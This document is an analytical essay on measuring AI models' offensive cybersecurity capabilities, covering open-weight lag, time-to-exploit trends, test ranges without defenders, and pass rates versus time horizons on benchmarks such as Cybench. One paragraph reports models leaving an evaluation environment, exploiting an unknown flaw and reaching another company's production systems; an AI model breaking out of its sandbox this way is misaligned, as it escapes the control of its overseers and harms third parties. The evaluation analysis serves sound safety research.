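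Some later firsts apply only to one developer's models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model solved one scenario that no earlier OpenAI model had solved. Another company's model may already have solved it, so a list of first-AI-solve dates shouldn't include this result without a check for earlier solves.

### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The developer can't monitor or withdraw private copies, so the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones gives defenders some idea of how long they have to prepare.

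To express the lag in months, an analyst can draw one trend line for closed models and another for open ones, with time horizon on a logarithmic scale. The horizontal gap between the lines shows how much earlier closed models reached the same horizon. If closed models double their horizon every D months,

lag = D × log₂(closed horizon / open horizon)

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5 lags the closed-model trend by 5.7 months in Lyptus's data. Lyptus's doubling time since 2024 is also 5.7 months, so GLM-5's horizon should be about half the trend's value at the time. With the 9.8-month doubling time since 2019, the same twofold difference would mean a lag of 9.8 months. Any error in the doubling time therefore carries over to the lag.

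A single figure for the lag is also accurate only if the trend lines for closed and open models are parallel. If closed models double every five months and open ones every seven, the lag grows by two months with each doubling.

AISI estimates how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier by matching individual models instead of fitting lines. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, July 2026) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks. Opus 4.6 was released 4.3 months earlier, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

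The longer estimate is based on fewer tests, because AISI has only a small set of ranges. It may also reflect the models' trouble sustaining a long plan rather than a lack of hacking skill. The 4-to-7-month range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model for hacking, so V4-Pro was at least seven months behind the best closed models on that test.

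These estimates give the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched, not the time open models will need to match today's best closed model. Suppose the best closed model has four times the horizon of the best open one, and the horizon of open models doubles every 5.7 months. Open models would then need 11.4 months to match that closed model, even if the last one they matched was only four months old at the time. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict when open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

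Kimi K3 made up part of that gap quickly by finishing The Last Ones in July, a lag of just over three months. On ExploitBench, though, it never ran arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, in any of 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. The strongest closed models did so on 20 tasks on average, so Kimi K3 has yet to catch up on that test.

Price can fall faster than capability spreads. AISI puts V4-Pro five months behind Opus 4.5 on the short tasks. On the tasks that both models solved every time, the average cost was $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4-Pro, about a forty-fifth as much. This comparison uses advertised prices and excludes tasks that either model sometimes failed.

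The lag in access for ordinary users may also be different. UK AISI and CAISI disabled the US closed models' system-level safeguards for testing, while Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. An open model can therefore make a capability widely usable before that model matches the best closed one.

### Time to exploit in real attacks

Security companies use a different calendar measure for real attacks, called time to exploit, which is the number of days from a vulnerability's disclosure or patch to its first observed use by an attacker. If a vendor releases a patch on 10 March and the first known attack comes on 20 March, the time to exploit is 10 days. If the first known attack comes on 3 March, it is minus 7 days. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, counts from the patch. It calls a flaw a zero-day if attackers first used it before the patch and an n-day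 if they first used it after.

Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's announcement of its annual report, estimates the mean for 2025 at minus seven days, meaning that first use in this sample came a week before the patch on average. A negative mean doesn't imply that every flaw was a zero-day. It also doesn't show how long attackers took to write their exploits, because nobody timed that work.

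Duo, a security company's news site, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* give earlier figures, and Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* covers 2023:

| Period | Mean time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020–early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
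| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

The timing of this fall fits poorly with AI as the cause. The mean fell by 70 days in total, 58 of them by 2023. According to AISI, the best models could still barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks in spring 2024.

Part of the decline came from a rise in the share of zero-days, from 62% of Mandiant's cases in 2021–2022 to 70% in 2023. If zero-days had an average time of zero, the n-days in the earlier sample must have averaged 84 days to give an overall mean of 32. Had attackers used both kinds as quickly as before, the larger share of zero-days would have lowered the mean to 25 days. The change in mix therefore doesn't fully explain the fall to five days, and Mandiant also found that attackers were using patched flaws sooner.

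The choice of cases can have a larger effect. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), a Mandiant study of 60 vulnerabilities from 2018 and 2019, included flaws catalogued in 2010 and 2012 that attackers were first seen using in 2019, long after the patches. One nine-year delay adds about 55 days to the mean of 60 cases. Mandiant's 2023 sample contained only flaws disclosed that year, so it couldn't include a delay that long. If the 63-day mean came from a sample like the one in *Think Fast*, and the analysts kept such extreme cases, the new selection rule could account for much of the later fall.

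Every version of the measure also leaves out flaws that nobody has exploited yet. The average that Mandiant published in March 2026 could include a zero-day from December 2025, but not a flaw from the same month that attackers first use in 2027.

The choice of starting date can determine whether time to exploit is positive or negative. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 11,079 published exploits. On average, they appeared 37 days after the patch but 23 days before the flaw's entry in the public CVE catalogue. These figures date the publication of exploit code, not attacks, but the starting date matters for attacks too. A slow vendor can also make time to exploit more negative without any change in what attackers do. If attacks start on 1 March, time to exploit is minus seven days with a patch on 8 March and minus 31 days with a patch on 1 April.

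Better detection has a similar effect because it lets investigators discover earlier attacks. In September 2025, extortionists told customers of Oracle's business software that they had stolen data. Mandiant later found evidence that attackers had exploited a flaw in the software as early as August. Some of the dates in Mandiant's 2023 sample were known only to the month or quarter, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*. If the dates are still that imprecise, the difference between minus one and minus seven days is too small to mean much.

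Counts of zero-days also don't show a sudden surge in 2025. GTIG, Google's threat intelligence group, counted 90, within the range of 60 to 100 a year seen over five years. This count covers only attacks that someone detected and disclosed. In its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), Mandiant says attackers used AI to work more productively, but it doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. The report's data end before the large gains of 2026, so they can't show what happened after that.

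Direct evidence of AI use is more informative than an average. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed in November. Attackers had used Claude for an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 organisations, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. September is only the latest possible date for the first such campaign, because earlier ones may have gone unnoticed. Anthropic could examine how people used its own model, but a developer has no such record when an attacker runs an open-weight model privately.

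In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an evaluation environment, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. This is better evidence than success on a simulated network that the skills transfer to real systems. But it is one case, and the models were running with reduced safeguards.

### What undefended networks leave out

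In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the model starts with access to the network, which contains a planted route to the goal. Neither has defenders or defensive software, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. The dates of first completion therefore show when a model could cross a small, weakly defended network, not when it could break into a well-run company.

Staying hidden may be a separate skill that improves more slowly. In March 2026, the NCSC considered AI-run attacks noisy and fairly easy to detect. Irregular found almost no difference on evasion tasks between GPT-6 Astra (52%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (51%), although Astra did better at finding and exploiting flaws. Astra's attacks on fully hardened targets also failed.

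Zero Energy added automated protection on its computers and had no planted route. But Help Net Security reports that the range had no security team or incident response, and that AISI had turned off an important Windows protection because it worked poorly on the simulated machines. Real companies usually rely on cloud services, which the range also lacked.

The Zero Energy test network had no employees to deceive and no neglected old systems, which made it harder to attack. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh says the network may be more secure than many live ones, but that the result doesn't show a model could evade a capable security team. A company with poorly maintained systems could therefore have been vulnerable to AI agents well before December 2026, while one that is closely monitored may still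 not be.

Detection times from real breaches don't settle the question either. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, organisations that discovered an intrusion themselves took about nine days to do so, far longer than GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours. But many of those intruders were trying to stay hidden, and a noisy agent might set off an alarm in its first hour.

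## How solve time compares with benchmark pass rates

A pass rate uses every attempt, whereas the date of a first completion can depend on one lucky attempt. AI developers also report pass rates more often than any measure based on time. But a pass rate depends on the tasks in the benchmark as well as on the model.

### One model, two pass rates

Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of one hour, and its logistic curve has a slope of 1 per doubling of human time. Its chance of success is then

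P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the number of doublings from the task's human time up to the horizon. A 15-minute task is two doublings below the horizon, so the model solves it 88% of the time. A four-hour task is two doublings above it, and the model solves it 12% of the time.

If 80% of a benchmark's tasks take 15 minutes and the rest take four hours, the model scores 73%. If the proportions are reversed, it scores 27%. Progress looks different on the two benchmarks as well:

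| Time horizon | 80% short tasks | 80% long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 59% | 18% |
| 1 hour | 73% | 27% |
| 2 hours | 82% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 89% | 60% |
| 8 hours | 94% | 78% |
| 16 hours | 97% | 90% |

Doubling the horizon from one hour to two adds about 9 points to the score on the first benchmark and 13 to the score on the second. The horizon doubles with each row, so if it also doubles at regular intervals in time, scores on the first benchmark rise more and more slowly, while gains on the second speed up and then slow down.

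A pass rate on a real test suite depends on the difficulty of the challenges as well as the model's ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes 15 web challenges, two of them hard, and 22 cryptography challenges, nine of them hard. A challenge counts as hard if a person would need more than about four hours to solve it. Among challenges with reported results, Opus 4.6 solved all 13 in web and 16 of 18 in cryptography. The model may be weaker at cryptography, or the cryptography challenges may be harder.

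Reporting results separately for each difficulty level helps if the levels are accurate. Irregular does this for FrontierCyber, a test on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of Easy, 15% of Medium and 17% of Hard challenges, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. Both did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so unless the differences are due to chance, the labels don't match how difficult the challenges are for these models. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the company predicts each challenge's difficulty before testing, then adjusts the estimate using the models' solutions and partial progress.

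### Cybench from 17.5% to 100%

When Cybench came out in 2024, the best of eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven of the 40 tasks (17.5%) without guidance, and the weakest solved two. With one attempt per task, seven successes are consistent with a true rate from about 9% to 32%.

Zhang and colleagues tested the agent under strict limits, allowing 15 steps per task and keeping only its instructions and last three exchanges in its context. Small changes to the agent's software also affected the results. In one task, the flag was split into pieces. When the software required GPT-4o to comment on each result before acting, the model identified what it had found as a fragment and looked for the rest. In three runs without that requirement, it submitted a fragment as the whole flag and failed.

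Zhang and colleagues also gave the models a live terminal, which runs a command only after a newline character. In one run, GPT-4o left out the newline and took eight more steps to correct the mistake, more than half of its step limit. With three attempts per task, the live terminal lowered GPT-4o's pass rate from 17.5% to 10% and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 17.5% to 20%.

Scores then rose, slowly at first and later very quickly. TakeoverBench, a website that reproduces Cybench's leaderboard, lists 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), 38% for Claude Opus 4 (May) and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September). Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* gives a top score of 82% for November 2025.

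This rise is too fast to fit the measured growth in time horizons. Cybench's first solve times are spread roughly evenly over about 9.5 doublings, so each doubling of the time horizon should add about 10 percentage points to the pass rate. Going from 20% to 82% in nine months would therefore take six doublings, or one every six or seven weeks, while AISI measured one every 4.7 months.

Part of the difference probably comes from the tests. According to Irregular, developers reported some of the scores themselves, using subsets of the tasks, and some older scores were lowered because models had seen the challenges in training. Correcting only the older scores would make the rise look steeper. First solve times may also be a poor measure of how hard a task is for models.

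But leaked solutions can't explain the whole rise. Irregular also has private challenges, which models are much less likely to have seen. The average success rate on the hard ones stayed near zero until mid-2025 and reached roughly 60% by late autumn. The models and agent software included in these averages changed over time, so better software may account for some of the gain.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 93% of single attempts at Cybench tasks, compared with 79% for Opus 4.5 and 60% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic ran 37 of the benchmark's 40 tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved each of the 37 at least once in 30 attempts. Anthropic called Cybench saturated and wrote in the same system card that it could "no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression".

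That statement covered all of Anthropic's cyber tests. Anthropic was right about Cybench but premature about CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities in open-source software. Opus 4.6 had scored only 66% on CyberGym, and two months later the benchmark could still separate models, with Claude Mythos Preview scoring 83% and Opus 4.6 scoring 67%.

Mythos Preview solved each of 35 Cybench tasks on all ten attempts. In the model's April 2026 system card, Anthropic judged the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative" about the best models. Anthropic had also found that its grader had marked some correct answers wrong. The corrected chart shows Opus 4.5 at 89% instead of 79% and Opus 4.6 at 100%, though it may also cover slightly different tasks. A ten-point correction is about as large as the gain expected when the time horizon doubles.

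By September 2026, Anthropic was highlighting other tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, when it compared Claude Mythos 5.1 with Claude Opus 5.

### The hardest task solved

The longest first solve time on Cybench's leaderboard puts human time next to the pass rate, but it rests on a single task.

In the 2024 results, four models had pass rates of 17.5%, 12.5% or 10%, but the hardest task each solved was the same one, with a solve time of 11 minutes. The hardest task solved by each of the other four models had a solve time of nine minutes, although three of them solved three tasks and one solved only two. The measure therefore sorted the eight models into only two groups.

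The solve time of the hardest task a model solves is also very sensitive to luck and leaked solutions. A model with a 2% chance of solving a five-hour task has a 45% chance of solving it at least once in 30 attempts. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had found a published solution to Robust CBC, its pass rate would have risen from 17.5% to 20%, but its hardest solve time would have risen from 11 minutes to almost 25 hours.

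Zhang and colleagues tried a less fragile alternative that weights each task by the base-2 logarithm of its first solve time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score falls from 17.5% to 8.38% because it solved only short tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro and two other models all have a pass rate of 7.5%, but Gemini's weighted score is 3.76% and the others' are 3.05% because Gemini solved somewhat longer tasks.

The weights depend on the unit of time, however. Robust CBC counts 10.5 times as much as the two-minute task when time is measured in minutes, but only 2.4 times as much when it is measured in seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that the weighted and ordinary scores showed much the same pattern, so the weighting adds little here.

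### NeuroGrid: more solves or faster solves

In the 72-hour NeuroGrid contest of November 2025, pass rates and solve times gave opposite impressions of where AI helped most. Hack The Box compared its AI-assisted and human-only tracks on both:

| Teams compared | Solve rate, AI-assisted ÷ human-only | Speed, AI-assisted ÷ human-only |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 10% of each track | 2.3 | 2.9 |
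| Top 5% of each track | 1.69 | 4.1 |

Judged by solve rate, AI helped the strongest teams least. Judged by speed, it helped them most.

Part of this contrast arises because solve rates cannot exceed 100%, while speed has no similar limit. If the best human teams solve half of the challenges, AI-assisted teams can have at most twice their solve rate. The speed figures also leave out teams that failed, and the top 5% contained only about six AI-assisted teams.

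The 3.2 also depends on Hack The Box's method, which was to divide the AI-assisted solve rate by the human one for each challenge and then average the ratios. Suppose 60% of AI-assisted teams and 50% of human teams solve one challenge, while 3% and 0.3% solve another. The ratios are 1.2 and 10, which average 5.6, although AI-assisted teams solve only 1.25 times as many challenges per team.

Hack The Box also reports average solve rates of 27% and 16%, a ratio of 1.7. These rates apparently cover only teams that solved at least one challenge. Including the active teams that solved none raises the ratio to about 2.7, so averaging the ratios probably explains the remaining difference from 3.2.

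The elite AI-assisted teams had a 69% higher solve rate, which is a large difference, although Hack The Box describes them as "Much Faster, Not Much More Capable". On its blog, the company makes a different mistake by presenting the speed advantage as "up to 4.1x more output", when these teams solved only 1.69 times as many challenges. The blog also reports that lower-performing AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower and often got stuck in unproductive loops.

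The best human team still beat the best AI-assisted team by 36 challenges to 32, and there were three challenges that no AI-assisted team solved. This is good evidence that AI assistance didn't guarantee success on the hardest problems, but weak evidence about how typical teams compare, because the human track had eight times as many active teams and so more chances to produce an exceptional one.

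Teams also chose their own track. Those able to set up an agent may have been more skilled to begin with, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI. Randomly assigning teams to tracks would address this. An independent check would also help because Hack The Box has a commercial interest in the results, but its report gives no team-level data.

### Strengths and weaknesses

| | Pass rate | Hardest task solved | Agent time | Time horizon |
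|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | When models solve everything | When a model solves the longest task | Later, since solved tasks can still get faster | When models rarely fail the longest tasks |
| Noise | Moderate with 40 tasks | High | High when runs or servers vary | High near the end of the suite |
| Cost | Low | Low | Low if software logs the runs | High for long tasks |
| Human times | Not needed | Needed for each task | Needed only to compare with people | Needed for each task |
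| Effect of one leaked solution | One extra task | Possibly the maximum score | One very fast solve | Largest on a long task |
| Explanation | Easy, but hides the task mix | Easy, but misleading | Easy | Difficult |

Repeated attempts reduce some of the noise in a pass rate, but they can't replace a varied set of tasks. In Anthropic's Firefox test, a model gets five attempts at each of 50 groups of browser crashes and has to turn a crash into working attack code. Anthropic reports in Mythos Preview's system card that almost every successful run used the same two bugs, whichever crash the model started from. The 250 attempts therefore measured skill with very few bugs. When Anthropic removed those two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better, possibly because it had been wasting its attempts on bugs it could recognise but not exploit.

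A time horizon takes more work to measure than a pass rate because it requires data on how long people take to solve the tasks. But it makes results from different mixes of tasks comparable, as long as those times are reliable.

### Choosing a measure

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can do a task at all should give it many attempts and a generous budget. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 (its pass@30). Pass@30 is therefore useful for assessing an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but much less useful for assessing one who gets a single chance.

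Measuring reliability requires the single-attempt success rate on each task, because an average can hide differences between tasks. An average of 93% over 37 tasks could mean that a model solves 34 of them every time and each of the other three about one time in seven, or that it has a 93% chance of solving any given task.

The fairest way to compare two systems' speed is to report agent time on the tasks both solve, along with the share of all tasks each system has solved at each point in time. The second measure includes the tasks a system fails to solve.

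Pass rates can rank models on the same tasks, but it is harder to use them to measure how fast the field is progressing, because a ten-point gain doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. A time horizon is the best measure of that speed as long as models still fail enough tasks and the tasks and budget stay fixed.

Evaluators who can't afford to collect human solve times can group tasks of similar difficulty and track the odds of success instead of the percentage. If the logistic curve holds, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds by the same factor. With the slope used above, successive doublings raise the pass rate on four-hour tasks from 12% to 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. Tracking the odds would show whether progress had sped up, but evaluators couldn't express that progress in hours without human times.

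### Success against time and budget

All these measures depend on how much work the evaluator lets the model do. Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, at different effort settings. The model scored 65.4% at maximum effort, 61.1% at medium effort with 23% fewer output tokens, and 55.1% at low effort with 40% fewer. Anthropic lists 59.8% for the older Opus 4.5, so the newer model can look better or worse depending on the setting.

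When AISI reports average success on 70 cyber tasks, it avoids this ambiguity by stating that each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. But the result still describes success at only one budget. Suppose one agent solves 50% of tasks with a million tokens and 55% with ten million, while another solves 30% and then 80%. Which agent is better depends on how many tokens the user can afford, and a test at either budget alone would not show this.

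Evaluators should publish a curve for each difficulty level showing the share of tasks solved at each budget. If the agent's software records when each success occurred, one set of runs at the largest budget can also supply the results for smaller ones. Evaluators should still do a few runs at smaller budgets as a check, because an agent that knows its budget may work differently.

Elapsed time needs its own curve because agents can work in parallel. Suppose an attempt uses a million tokens and succeeds 20% of the time. Ten independent attempts use ten million tokens and have an 89% chance of at least one success, whether they run one after another or in parallel, but running them in parallel takes a tenth of the time. Readers need both the token budget and the elapsed time to see that the parallel attempts finish sooner and that they use ten times as many tokens as a single attempt.

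The same approach would make NeuroGrid easier to interpret. Hack The Box could publish the share of active teams in each track that had solved each challenge after one, six, 24 and 72 hours. These figures would include teams that failed, and readers could see whether AI-assisted teams solved more challenges or mainly solved the same ones sooner. The company would also need to report what the agents cost to run, which its report omits.
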